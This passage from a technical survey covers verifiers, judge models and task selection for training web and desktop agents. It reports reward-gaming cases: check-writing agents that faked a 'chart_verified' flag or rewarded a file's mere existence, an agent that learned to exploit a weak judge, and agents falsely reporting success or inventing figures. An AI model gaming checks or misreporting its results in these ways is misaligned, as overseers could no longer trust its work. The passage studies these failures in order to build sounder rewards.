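Shi and colleagues conclude that developers should test a check before using it, by corrupting correct results and confirming that the score falls. For the hotel task, that would mean changing the guest count, then the arrival date, then the room, and expecting a score of 0 each time. They also conclude that an error in any essential fact, such as a headline number, should fail the whole attempt, and that developers should use the scores of individual items only for partial credit. Echoverse's rule of taking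 the lower score already works in a similar way.

Gates can also be too strict. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent reads e-mails, finds an approval letter among decoys and compiles a checklist across ten files. The grader makes one comparison with a reference file, and a leading model scored 0 while two weaker models scored 1. In another task, an agent that schedules the right meeting with a small difference in format or timing gets the same 0 as one that never tried. A gate should therefore cover only facts that a user would insist on.

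Programs give identical results the same score. When Shi and colleagues gave their judge model three identical copies of one piece of work, it scored them 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, while their program gave all three the same score.

### Separating the builder from the check-writer

People can't write checks by hand for tens of thousands of tasks. For CUA-Gym's 32,112 tasks, Wang and colleagues split the work between two coding agents, a Generator and a Discriminator. The Generator reads the task and writes one script that creates the starting state and another that creates the goal state, which is what a correct attempt should leave behind. The Discriminator writes the check. It can read the task description and inspect both states, but it has no access to the Generator's scripts or working files.

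Wang and colleagues separated the jobs because an agent that does both tends to write the easiest check, one that looks for traces of how it built the goal state. Suppose it builds the goal state of the hotel task by inserting reservation number 9001, and then writes a check that looks for number 9001. The check appears to work because it passes the goal state and fails the starting state. But an agent that books the room through the website gets a different number, so the check rejects a valid booking.

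In early prototypes, the check-writer could read the setup scripts, and it took other shortcuts. One check set a variable called "chart_verified" to true without examining any chart, then awarded points because the variable was true. Another awarded points if a file existed, whatever it contained.

In the final system, a third agent accepts a task only when five conditions hold:

1. The script for the starting state runs without errors.
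2. The script for the goal state runs without errors.
3. The check gives the goal state exactly 1.
4. The check gives the starting state exactly 0.
5. The check contains none of a list of forbidden patterns, such as points for a file's mere existence.

If a condition fails, the Discriminator describes the problem and the Generator revises its scripts, for up to five rounds. One task required an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario in a spreadsheet. The Generator copied the pessimistic figures into both, and its goal state scored only 0.65 on the check. In the next round the Generator corrected the figures, and the score rose to 1.

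The fourth condition prevents the τ-bench fault, since an agent that does nothing leaves the starting state unchanged. The Discriminator's instructions also rule out points for anything already true at the start.

These conditions test each check on only two states, one fully right and one untouched. Most failed attempts end somewhere between them, as the booking for one guest does, so a check can meet the conditions and still misjudge these attempts. In one of CUA-Gym's published examples, the agent reads the results of a poll in a team-chat application and makes a slide deck with the vote totals for ten product features. Each total is worth 0.0125 points, so a deck with the wrong total for the winning feature would still score 0.9875. Shi and colleagues found the same dilution. The check also searches each table row for the total as text, so "131" would pass where the answer is 31.

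### What the later filters remove

Tasks that meet the five conditions go through two more filters. In the first, several language models from different developers read the instruction, the states and the check, then vote on whether to keep the task. They can propose a clearer instruction, but they must reject a task whose states or check need changing. Their prompt lists fatal faults, such as a check that tests traces of the implementation instead of the user's goal, or one that depends heavily on which windows are open. This filter removed about 3,100 tasks.

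For the second filter, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts each remaining task several times. Both the check and a judge model, which examines the final screenshot, score each attempt. If both give every attempt 0, the task may be impossible, and the team removes it. If both pass the first attempt, the task may be trivial, and the team keeps fewer such tasks. If the two scores differ by more than a set amount, the task goes back to the Discriminator, because the check may be too narrow or the instruction too vague. This filter removed another 1,278 tasks.

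Together, the filters removed about 12% of the tasks that had met all five conditions. Each finished task cost about $0.43, including $0.32 for the virtual machines.

Wang and colleagues take their agents' steady improvement during reinforcement learning as a sign that the checks are sound, because exploitable rewards often make training unstable. This evidence is indirect. Their runs varied the amount of training data, whereas a direct test of the separation would compare them with a run that used checks written by a single agent.

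### Executable checks and judge models as training signals

Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that coded checks agreed with people more often than a judge model did in *OpenComputer*, a collection of 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. The advantage was largest when success depended on details of an application's data that screenshots don't show reliably.

Their checks needed repairs first, and a judge model helped find the faults. For each application, a strong agent attempted about 15 fairly easy tasks. The check and the judge model then assessed the same finished run, one requirement at a time. Where they disagreed and the check was at fault, a coding agent corrected the check and ran it again on the same final state. The coding agent was not allowed to change the task or the recorded run. This method risks copying the judge's mistakes into the check.

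The reward in OpenComputer is the share of a task's checks that pass, with about seven checks per task. GPT-5.4 earned an average reward of 88.4% but fully completed only 68.3% of the tasks. Anyone training on such a reward has to decide how much an almost finished task should count.

The VeriEnv project comes closer to testing whether an agent learns more from one kind of verdict than from the other, which agreement with people does not show. For each task, a language model writes an instruction and a short validation program that queries the replica's data. In one task, the agent must sort the apartments in Columbus, Ohio, by price and report the first one's name and minimum rent. The program runs the same search, which confirms that the task is possible, and returns the answer. The agent passes the final check only if its reply includes the name "Reed-Hill Apartments".

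Chae and colleagues compared VeriEnv with PAE, which uses a judge model to decide whether each attempt succeeded, so they were also comparing verifiers. The VeriEnv agents improved more than the PAE agents, and more steadily. Their lead was largest on the shop and the content management system.

Chae and colleagues point out that some of PAE's tasks are ambiguous and have several plausible answers, so the judge model can count a failed attempt as a success. For example, an agent that never reaches the intended recipe page can still pass if its final page contains something that looks relevant. VeriEnv's tasks have one definite answer, so checking them requires no interpretation.

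Clearer tasks alone would help an agent learn, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the verifier matters. VeriEnv's checks also gave wrong verdicts, mostly because of faulty resets. Chae and colleagues say rerunning the validation programs reliably finds and fixes these errors. Without that step, a coded check gives the same wrong verdict every time.

The comparison also covers only supervised fine-tuning on successful trajectories. For reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues cite ZeroGUI, an earlier project that relied on judge models and whose experiments showed that false positives destabilised training. A team could isolate the verifier's effect by collecting one set of trajectories on replica sites, selecting the successes once with coded checks and once with a judge model, and training a separate agent on each selection.

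## Judging success with a model when the data are hidden

A live site's database is out of the trainer's reach, so a judge model has to decide from the trajectory alone.

### What a judge model receives and returns

In OpenWebRL, Yang and colleagues give the judge model the task, a list of the agent's actions with the browser's message after each one, the final answer, and three recent screenshots. They instruct it to trust the screenshots over the action list or the answer if they conflict, and to fail an attempt that completes only part of a task. The judge must explain its reasoning and then write either SUCCESS or NOT SUCCESS.

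A small program turns the judge's verdict into 1 or 0. It looks for "NOT SUCCESS" first, because "SUCCESS" appears in both verdicts, and it counts an unreadable reply as 0. To save money, the system calls the judge only if the agent ended the task itself and gave an answer. If the judge takes too long to reply, the trainer can leave the attempt out of training instead of counting it as a failure.

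In one example, the agent had to find the closest five-star dentist to zip code 98011. It typed "dentist" into a health directory, applied the five-star filter and reported a dentist 0.2 miles away. But the agent never entered the zip code, and the directory searched around Quincy, Washington. The judge model found the town's name in the screenshots and marked the attempt as a failure.

Three screenshots are not always enough, because in the hotel task, for example, the number of guests might appear only on the results page, several steps before the confirmation. Judge designs differ mainly in how they handle this problem.

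### WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge

For WebVoyager, He and colleagues gave GPT-4V the task, the agent's answer and the last *k* screenshots, where the developer chooses *k*. Its verdicts matched those of human evaluators 85.3% of the time. This judge doesn't receive the list of actions. It also has to find the important detail among possibly dozens of screenshots, and a false claim in the agent's answer can mislead it.

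WebJudge, which Xue and colleagues built for Online-Mind2Web, first uses a model to extract the key points of the task, such as the dates and the price limit. The model then scores each screenshot for relevance from 1 to 5 and gives a verdict based on the most relevant screenshots and the full list of actions. WebJudge leaves out the agent's answer so that false claims can't influence the verdict, but this makes it likely to miss cases where the agent opens the right page and reports the wrong number. In a direct comparison, WebJudge agreed with people 85.7% of the time, against 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge.

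Developers can also give the judge every screenshot instead of selecting some. *MyPCBench* (2026), a test of agents on personal computing tasks, has written criteria for each task and calls the judge once per criterion, including every screenshot each time. Tasks have 6.5 criteria on average, so the judge reads the whole trajectory about six or seven times per task, and the project uses a small, cheap model as the judge.

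### The Universal Verifier

Microsoft's Universal Verifier, released in April 2026, selects screenshots separately for each requirement of the task (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, 2026).

The process begins with a rubric, a list of criteria each worth a number of points. For the hotel task, the criteria might be searching with the right dates and guests, choosing a room below 150 euros, completing the booking, and reporting the booking number. A model writes the rubric from the task alone, before seeing the trajectory. In early versions, the model wrote the rubric and scored the attempt in a single call, and it tended to choose criteria that fitted what the agent had done.

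Mistakes in the rubric affect every later step, and Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of the verifier's improvement during development to better rubrics. Many early rubrics included requirements that weren't in the task. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then songs by its performers on Spotify. The rubric also required ticket information and links to both sites, so a good attempt scored 5 out of 9 and failed. The improved rubric dropped those three criteria, and the same attempt scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

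An agent should also lose points only once for the same mistake. In another task, the agent had to find the person with the longest last name among the members of two boy bands and report that person's net worth. It lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but it could still earn the points for looking up Timberlake's net worth. Some criteria are conditional. If a task asks for the price of a window seat on a certain flight, the criterion for reporting the price counts only if the flight exists.

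Next, a model scores each screenshot's relevance to each criterion. For each criterion, the verifier keeps the few highest-scoring screenshots, breaking ties in favor of later ones because they show a more recent state. The screenshot with the guest count can therefore reach the judge even if twenty more follow it. A model then writes down what each selected screenshot shows about the criterion.

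The verifier scores the rubric twice, once from the action list alone and once with evidence from the screenshots. A difference between the two scores can reveal that the agent made something up. In one case, an agent summarising a research paper reported an improvement of 6.2%, although the page it had opened gave 2.8%.

The result is two separate judgments. The process score measures how well the agent worked:

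process score = points earned ÷ points available, counting only the criteria that apply

The outcome is yes if a reasonable user would consider the task done, and no otherwise. Such a user would accept a price of $5.95 rounded to $6, but not a warranty they didn't ask for.

The process score doesn't penalise failures that the agent could not have avoided, such as a login page without a password, a sold-out product or a closed business. It does penalise avoidable ones, including wrong dates, invented facts and giving up after one try. Applied to the hotel task, the rules work like this:

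| What happened | Process score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent books the right room | Full | Success |
| The hotel is full on those dates, and the agent reports this | Full | Failure |
| The site blocks the agent, which books the same room on another site | Full | Success |
| The agent books the wrong dates | Reduced | Failure |
| The agent books the right room and adds a paid breakfast | Reduced | Failure |
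| The agent reports a booking that the screenshots contradict | Reduced | Failure |

A trainer could use either number as a reward, and a later section covers process scores in that role.

A rubric written in advance can't cover everything an agent might do wrong, so the verifier makes a separate pass for unrequested side effects. One agent, asked to compare the shipping options for a car part at two shops, also added the part to a shopping cart. Unlike Echoverse's state check, this pass can catch such extra changes, as well as anything the agent did and later undid. But it can find only what the actions and screenshots show.

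All this takes many model calls. A trajectory with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65. Most of the calls can run at the same time, and a smaller model can score the screenshots for relevance. Shorter trajectories need fewer calls, but even at 30 each, a training run with 43,200 verdicts, like OpenWebRL's, would need about 1.3 million.

Rosset and colleagues also had a coding agent, Claude Code, design the prompts for such a verifier from scratch. The agent reached about 70% of the human expert's quality in 5% of the time. It mostly adjusted thresholds and wording for individual cases, whereas the expert found general rules, such as separating minor faults from critical ones. When the agent started from the expert's finished prompts, it improved them.

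### How often the judges agree with people

Raw agreement can be misleading. If 20% of attempts succeed, a judge that fails every attempt agrees with people 80% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A judge that marks every attempt as a failure gets a κ of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. The two kinds of mistake need separate figures. The false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that the judge passes, and the false negative rate is the share of successful attempts that it rejects.

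Rosset and colleagues compared three judges with human labels on attempts by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. In-house experts labelled 140 attempts at tasks from WebTailBench, a set of less common web tasks. Outside annotators labelled 106 attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks. The table gives the results for outcomes, with false positive rates (FPR) and false negative rates (FNR).

| Judge and model | WebTailBench: FPR | FNR | κ | Online-Mind2Web: FPR | FNR | κ |
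|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier rarely passes a failed attempt, but it rejects almost a third of the successful ones. WebVoyager's judge did far worse in this test than in its original one. The agent, the tasks and the judge's underlying model had all changed, so a judge's agreement rate in one setting is a poor predictor of its rate in another.

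Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier's advantage comes from its design and not from a stronger model. The κ values support this, since the older judges remain well behind even with GPT-5.2. But the model strongly affects false positives. Switching to GPT-5.2 cut the false positive rate of WebVoyager's judge from 45% to 10% on WebTailBench. The Universal Verifier's rate was 36% when it ran entirely on GPT-4o, so a rate near zero required both the design and the stronger model.

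The 1% figure is also probably too favourable, because the team used the same 140 attempts while developing the verifier. The 8% on Online-Mind2Web is a better guide to new tasks, but the verifier could have influenced the human labels it was compared with. The annotators first judged each attempt on their own, then read the verifier's verdict and reasons and could change their judgments. The comparison uses their later labels.

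The verifier agreed with the earlier labels 79% of the time, about as often as two human annotators agreed with each other (80%), but its κ was lower, at 0.39 compared with 0.57. It also rejected 62% of the attempts that people had passed. The claim that it agrees with people as often as they agree with each other therefore depends on using raw agreement rather than κ, or on letting people read its verdict first. Its false positive rate was still low against the earlier labels, at 5%.

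The annotators changed about 17% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. A well-written explanation may have swayed some of them, but others had missed real mistakes. One annotator had passed an agent that set all the right filters for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911, then noticed a cheaper car in the results.

Judges also tend to be too lenient in other tests. *OSReward* (2026) tested 27 judge models on attempts across several kinds of device and found them far more likely to accept an agent's false report of success than to reject a real success. In *EVIDENT* (2026), three judge models did better, matching human labels on 88% to 92% of 126 trajectories. They rarely disagreed with people about whether the task was done, but disagreed more often about whether the agent had evidence for its claims.

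Giving the verifier more access can reduce these mistakes. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that inspects the application itself before giving a verdict. Its false positive rate on OSWorld was 13.9%, compared with 27.9% for a judge that used screenshots. It gave no verdict on 22% of the attempts, which counted as failures in that comparison. On a live site, a verifier could inspect only what the site lets a visitor see.

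### What a noisy judge does to the training data

A false positive rate of 22% may sound tolerable, but its effect depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, 20 of them succeed, and the judge passes 90% of the successful ones, which is 18. With a false positive rate of 22%, the judge also passes 17.6 of the 80 failures. About half of the passed attempts are then failures. In general:

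share of passed attempts that failed = (1 − *s*) × FPR ÷ [*s* × (1 − FNR) + (1 − *s*) × FPR]

Here *s* is the share of attempts that succeed.

| False positive rate | Successes passed | Failures passed | Share of passed attempts that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 18 | 36 | 67% |
| 22% | 18 | 17.6 | 49% |
| 2% | 18 | 1.6 | 8% |

Filtering trajectories with the judge in the first row would produce a dataset in which two out of three examples are failed attempts. With its Online-Mind2Web rates of 8% false positives and 31% false negatives, the Universal Verifier would accept 13.8 true successes and 6.4 failures, so nearly a third of the selected examples would still be failed attempts.

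The problem is worst on hard tasks. If only 5% of attempts succeed, 82% of those selected by the judge with a 22% false positive rate are failures. At a success rate of 60%, that share falls to 14%. The same judge therefore becomes more useful as the agent improves.

An overall agreement rate does not determine what share of the attempts a judge passes are actually failures. Kar and colleagues report that their judge agreed with people 88% of the time, which means 12 mistakes in every 100 attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds on 20 of those 100. If all the mistakes are false positives, the judge passes 20 successes and 12 failures, so 38% of the passed attempts are wrong. If all the mistakes are false negatives, the judge passes only successes.

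In reinforcement learning, false positives can create a training signal where there should be none. OpenWebRL runs GRPO on groups of five rollouts. If all five fail and the judge is right each time, they get the same reward and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. If the judge's mistakes are independent, a false positive rate of 22% gives it a 71% chance of passing at least one of the five, compared with about 10% at a rate of 2%. Unless it passes all five, the algorithm then makes the actions in a failed attempt more likely, even though that attempt was no better than the others.

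Random mistakes of this kind partly cancel out over many tasks, unlike consistent ones, which an agent can learn to exploit.

False negatives also cause problems. When a judge is used to filter a dataset, they only remove good examples, which a trainer can replace by running the agent more often. In GRPO, however, a rejected success counts as a failure, so the algorithm may discourage correct actions. A very strict judge such as the Universal Verifier is therefore a more obvious choice for filtering than for reinforcement learning.

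AgentRewardBench measured how often a judge's approval is correct, or its precision. Experts labeled 1,302 trajectories from four agents on five benchmarks, and the project compared the verdicts of 12 judges with the experts' labels. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the attempts each judge approved were failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 69.4%, GPT-4o 68.1% and GPT-4o mini 64.5%.

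The experts judged that about 27% of the attempts had succeeded. At that rate, GPT-4o's results imply a false positive rate of only about 14%, but nearly a third of its approvals were still wrong. Its precision was 93.8% on WorkArena, a set of workplace software tasks, but 59.6% on the harder version, WorkArena++.

The benchmarks' own rule-based checks, which under-report success, would instead cost a trainer some good trajectories.

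Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 trajectories that the AgentRewardBench experts had labelled as successful and considered 8 of them failures. In one, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a phone screenshot. The precision of the 12 judges would probably be even lower by this stricter standard.

### Distilling a cheaper judge

A typical OpenWebRL run uses 43,200 verdicts, which cost about $545.50 from GPT-4.1, or 1.3 cents each. To avoid this cost, Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to imitate GPT-4.1, a technique called distillation. They trained it to reproduce GPT-4.1's reasoning and verdicts on 12,500 varied rollouts. At the same price per verdict, labelling those rollouts would cost about $158, so using the judge could save more than the labels cost within the first run, leaving aside the cost of training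 and running it.

The researchers then tested the small judge on 500 other rollouts from different stages of training. It agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of them, more often than GPT-4o or a 7-billion-parameter version of WebJudge did.

The small judge also worked as a reward. The agent trained with it averaged 68.3% across three live benchmarks, compared with 68.4% for the agent trained with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The small judge's agent scored 5.2 points lower on WebVoyager and 4.7 points higher on DeepShop. Distillation was necessary for this result, since an agent trained with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model as its judge learned to exploit that judge.

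The small judge's agreement with GPT-4.1 doesn't measure its accuracy, because it learns from GPT-4.1's verdicts, including the wrong ones. The two models differ on 10.2% of rollouts. If GPT-4.1 were right 85% of the time, the small judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 74.8%, if it is wrong every time they differ, to 95.2%, if it is always right in those cases. Mistakes that both models make, such as believing the same kind of false report, count as agreement.

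Human labels provide a more direct test. On AgentRewardBench, the small judge had a precision of 72.8%, so more than a quarter of the attempts it passed were failures by the experts' standard. It also found only 72.5% of the successes. Yang and colleagues consider these results a lower bound, because the benchmark's agents used different actions and its records lack the browser messages that the judge was trained to read. These differences reasonably explain part of the gap, but the comparison doesn't include GPT-4.1, so it can't show how many of the small judge's mistakes were inherited from that model.

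The agents' benchmark scores are better evidence that the small judge gave a useful reward, because the official scoring used other models, GPT-4o and o4-mini. However, those models may share some of GPT-4.1's weaknesses.

*SeekJudge* (2026) uses a single small open model, with 9 billion parameters, as its judge. The judge starts assessing an attempt while the agent is still working, which shortens the wait for a reward. In reinforcement learning, agents trained with this judge matched or outperformed agents trained with the environments' own rule-based rewards.

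## Writing tasks and selecting those the agent can learn from

Even with a perfect verifier, an agent learns little or nothing from a task if the instruction is vague or impossible, or if it already completes the task every time. Rollouts on these tasks still use as much compute as any others.

### What makes a task useful

Amazon AGI Lab gives "Buy a shirt" as an example of a poor task, because an agent could pass by buying the first shirt on the front page. Its better example is "Buy the cheapest blue cotton shirt available in size M", which requires the agent to search, filter, compare prices across several pages of results, and check the material and size before it buys. On a replica shop with a fixed database, this task also has a definite answer that a state check can look up. The lab concludes that task design matters more than the number of tasks.

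A task should be specific enough to check, possible to complete through the site's interface, and hard enough to require a skill. In Echoverse's hardest date-picker tasks, the instruction describes the date indirectly, as "the last Thursday of January 2026" or as the day ten business days after another date. The agent has to work out the date and then find it in an unfamiliar calendar.

Pandya and colleagues tested whether such demands matter. They built practice material for two real sites, the recipe site Allrecipes and Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. They trained one model on short, self-contained tasks and another on tasks in which an early action changes what is possible later. On the live Hugging Face site, the first model scored 48%, the same as the starting model, and the second scored 65%. On Allrecipes, the starting model scored 80%, the first model 75% and the second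 85%. Each test had only a few dozen tasks, so the drop to 75% is a difference of about two tasks and weak evidence that short tasks do harm. The Hugging Face gain, about six tasks out of 37, is more convincing.

### Where tasks come from

A language model that writes tasks without looking at the environment often refers to things that don't exist. The *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to open a quarterly report on a desktop that has no such file. These tasks waste rollouts, and a model trained on them can learn to invent what it can't find. The project therefore gives the task writer, and the judge that checks its work, a description of everything placed on the machine during setup. Restricting tasks to what is visible on the screen would rule out too much, such as files in folders and background tabs.

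On a replica site, the database can serve the same purpose. In Echoverse, agents write tasks about items in the database, and other agents check that a person would plausibly make each request and that the difficulty label fits the work involved. Wang and colleagues reverse this order in CUA-Gym. Their model first writes each instruction with a list of the files, records and application states it requires, and the Generator then builds a matching starting state.

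Bai and colleagues assembled WebGym, a set of tasks for training on live sites, from ten existing collections. One collection supplied about 146,000 tasks, nearly all on different websites, and another supplied about 128,000 on just 13 sites. As a result, WebGym's 292,092 training tasks cover 127,645 websites, but about half of the tasks are on just 20 of those sites.

GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each task, listing groups of facts that a successful attempt must establish. A task's difficulty is the number of facts in its rubric. In one task, the agent must find an upcoming piano concert in the US or Canada by a prize winner of the Chopin Competition. The rubric has two facts about which concerts qualify, three about the pianist and four about the concert, so the task's difficulty is nine.

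WebGym also uses the rubrics to make easier tasks. If a task has at least two groups of facts, and at least one group has three or more, GPT-4o writes new tasks from smaller combinations of the groups. Each combination must include a group of at least three facts, so that the new task isn't trivial. The concert task yields five new tasks, with difficulties from three to seven. About 80% of WebGym's tasks have only one to three facts. Agents needed an average of 7.8 steps for these and 11.9 for tasks with seven or more, so the number of facts is only a rough measure of the work a task takes.

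### New tasks from the agent's failures

In 2024, researchers who wanted to train agents on WebArena's sites had the sites but few tasks. The available training set had only about 1,000 instructions. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WebRL*, let the agent's own failures determine what to add. Their training ran in eight phases, and each phase began with a new set of tasks:

1. A language model wrote variations on instructions that the agent had failed to complete.
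2. A second model, the critic, estimated the agent's chance of success from the starting page. The team kept tasks with scores between 0.05 and 0.75.
3. GPT-4o removed tasks that were impossible on WebArena's sites, following a prompt that the team had written after reviewing generated tasks by hand.

Some of the new tasks were easier or clearer than the ones the agent had failed. For example, one second-phase task asked for order quantities from a sales report "with a yearly interval", where an earlier task had said only "for the year". Others were harder, such as one that compared the largest pending orders with the largest completed ones.

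Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, scored 4.8% on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite before any training and 20.6% after supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations. WebRL raised its score to 42.4%, compared with 17.6% for GPT-4-Turbo, a much stronger model at the time. When Qi and colleagues used only the tasks from the first phase, the agent improved more slowly and levelled off at a lower score. The tasks added in later phases therefore account for part of the gain, and the rest came from other parts of the method, such as replaying earlier successes. Performance deteriorated over time without this replay.

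Later projects have adapted the idea. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) uses a pool of 1,573 tasks that its developers had filtered for feasibility. After each phase, a model picks the tasks most similar to the ones the agent just failed. The model writes new tasks only for categories with few in the pool, such as map navigation.

### Testing whether a task can be solved

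During training, an impossible task looks just like one that is too hard for the agent, since every rollout fails in both cases. WebRL asks a language model whether a task is possible, which takes the least compute of the available tests but doesn't involve trying the task.

Chae and colleagues' validation programs confirm that an answer exists in the replica's data, but not that a user could reach it through the site's pages. People checked a sample of the tasks and found that 90% were possible as described.

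A successful attempt is stronger proof that a task is possible, provided that the verifier is right. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilds real websites as local copies, accepted a task only after an agent had completed it and an evaluator had passed the result. This produced 12,984 tasks on the copies. However, such a test rejects any task that is possible but too hard for the agent testing it.

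A program can also search for a solution without a skilled agent. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes a procedure that starts from the task's initial state and tries every available action, then every action from each resulting state, up to a fixed number of steps. If it reaches a state that satisfies the task, the task is possible. Otherwise, it marks the task as blocked, although a longer route might exist. The number of routes grows quickly with their length. With 20 possible actions per page, there are 400 two-step sequences and about 10 trillion ten-step sequences, though the procedure saves some work by skipping states already visited.

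Echoverse tests a task by having an agent try it in the browser, with access to the site's source code and database. The agent can therefore distinguish a request that the site can't fulfil from one that is merely difficult. None of the models that Pandya and colleagues later trained or evaluated was used in this test, so the task set doesn't favour tasks that one of those models could already do.

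### How often a task produces a learning signal

With an outcome reward of 0 or 1, a group in which every rollout succeeds, or every rollout fails, has no effect on a GRPO update. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the rollouts are independent, the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures is:

chance of a mixed group = 1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸

Here *p*⁸ is the chance that all eight succeed, and (1 − *p*)⁸ is the chance that all eight fail.

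| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group | Average rollouts per mixed group | Chance of one to three successes in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 8.1 | 88% |
| 30% or 70% | 94% | 8.5 | 75% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 14.0 | 34% |
| 2% or 98% | 15% | 53.6 | 8% |

A task with a 2% success rate therefore requires more than six times as many rollouts per useful group as a task with a 50% success rate. A task the agent almost always completes is just as inefficient.

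### Three ways to select by difficulty

Amazon AGI Lab tracks the agent's recent success rate on each task and trains mostly on tasks in a middle band, for example about 30% to 70%. Within that band, at least 94% of groups of eight attempts would include both successes and failures. The selection changes during training because a task that was too hard earlier may become suitable.

Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SCALECUA*, a project on desktop tasks, describe a similar sampler in detail and test it. They first discard tasks with a success rate outside a range such as 10% to 90%. After each round, the new estimate for a task is 80% of the old estimate plus 20% of the latest success rate. If a task stood at 50% and all its latest rollouts succeeded, its estimate would rise to 60%. The probability of choosing a task is highest at 50% and falls on either side:

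weight = exp(−(*p* − 0.5)² ÷ (2 × 0.25²))

A task with a 10% or 90% success rate gets about 28% of the weight of a task at 50%. The sampler fills a fifth of each batch at random so that the agent still practices other tasks. The full system scored 68.7% on OSWorld, compared with 63.7% without this sampler. Training rewards were also higher than with uniform sampling or a fixed easy-to-hard schedule, but this is weaker evidence because the choice of tasks itself affects the average reward.

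Pandya and colleagues select tasks only once, before reinforcement learning. The starting agent attempted each candidate task four times, and they kept the tasks it completed one, two or three times. After balancing the numbers across five sites, they had 353 different tasks, 189 of them labelled "hard". Four attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. As the last column of the table shows, this filter would reject about one in eight tasks with an ideal 50% success rate and keep about one in twelve with a 2% rate. It also can't adjust as the agent improves, though this matters less in a run that goes through the tasks only about twice.

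The filter also can't replace a solvability test if the verifier makes mistakes. A judge model with a false positive rate of 8% would pass between one and three of the four attempts at an impossible task 28% of the time, and the task would then enter the training set.

The third practice is to discard uniform groups during training, an approach that many projects take from DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm published in 2025. *DSPO* (2025), which trains search agents, uses a group only if it contains at least one success and at least one failure. This method needs no estimate of difficulty and always reflects the agent's current ability, but it has to generate a group before it can tell whether the group is useful. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, draws 12 times as many prompts as it needs, generates 16 answers to each, and drops the uniform groups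 before the compute-intensive update.

That is a reasonable trade when answers are short text, but in browsing, as Bai and colleagues point out, rollouts usually take far longer than updates. Discarding groups would then save only the time spent on updates, so it makes more sense as a supplement to selecting tasks in advance.

The case for training on tasks of medium difficulty also depends on the algorithm. Bai and colleagues trained the agent only to imitate successful rollouts, so an easy task still contributed whenever the agent completed it. In their experiments, success rates on unseen websites peaked at 34.5% with a mix weighted towards medium and hard tasks, 36.9% with easy tasks alone, and 38.2% with uniform sampling from the whole set. They attribute the poor result for harder tasks to overfitting, since WebGym has far fewer of them and the agent saw the same ones repeatedly.

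### Tasks the agent never solves

Under all three practices, if the agent never completes a task, the trainer drops the task or gets no signal from it, so the agent doesn't learn the required skill. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods on an artificial problem that the starting model never solved. The model never earned a reward under any of them, even the two that estimated the value of intermediate steps and trained for about five times as long. All four methods succeeded on a version that the model solved about 20% of the time at the start.

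One remedy is to break the task up. Lv and colleagues' system finds the first step at which a failed attempt went wrong and splits the task into smaller ones, each with its own starting state and verifier. It also combines tasks the agent can already do into harder ones. Adding both kinds of task together raised the OSWorld score from 64.6% to 68.7%, so the experiment doesn't show how much splitting alone contributed.

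Another option is to retest rejected tasks later. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) filters the unused part of its dataset with newer versions of the model as training proceeds, so it can add questions that were once too hard.

Some tasks with no early successes become solvable later in training, even without special treatment. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) followed 40 such tasks through training. Ordinary GRPO eventually solved 27 of them at least once in four trials, and the paper's variant, TriGRPO, solved 36. The number solved in all four trials rose from 7 to 17. Permanently excluding these tasks after a few failed attempts would have been a mistake.

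A trainer can also get a signal from a group whose rollouts all fail. *RMSWeb* (2026) keeps groups unsuitable for a relative update and uses them for supervised learning, although it trains on recorded data rather than in a live browser. Step rewards can also help. Pandya and colleagues rewarded their agent for each productive step as well as for the outcome, and the step rewards can differ between steps even when every rollout fails. Their statement that a task with four failures contributes nothing is therefore true only of the outcome reward, and some of the tasks their filter removed might have been useful.

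## Generating trajectories and keeping the successful ones

A developer can also train an agent without reinforcement learning by using the verifier as a filter. A strong teacher model attempts the tasks, and a smaller student model learns from the successful attempts.

### The basic procedure

1. The teacher attempts each task, often several times.
2. Simple rules discard attempts that contain malformed actions or never reach a final answer.
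3. The verifier discards attempts that did not complete the task.
4. Developers remove near-duplicates.
5. The student trains on the remaining trajectories by supervised fine-tuning.

In the last step, each action becomes a separate example, with the history hₜ as the input and the teacher's response aₜ as the target. Training makes these responses more probable by minimising

loss = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

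In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) turned 2,322 successful trajectories into 16,353 training examples, about seven per trajectory.

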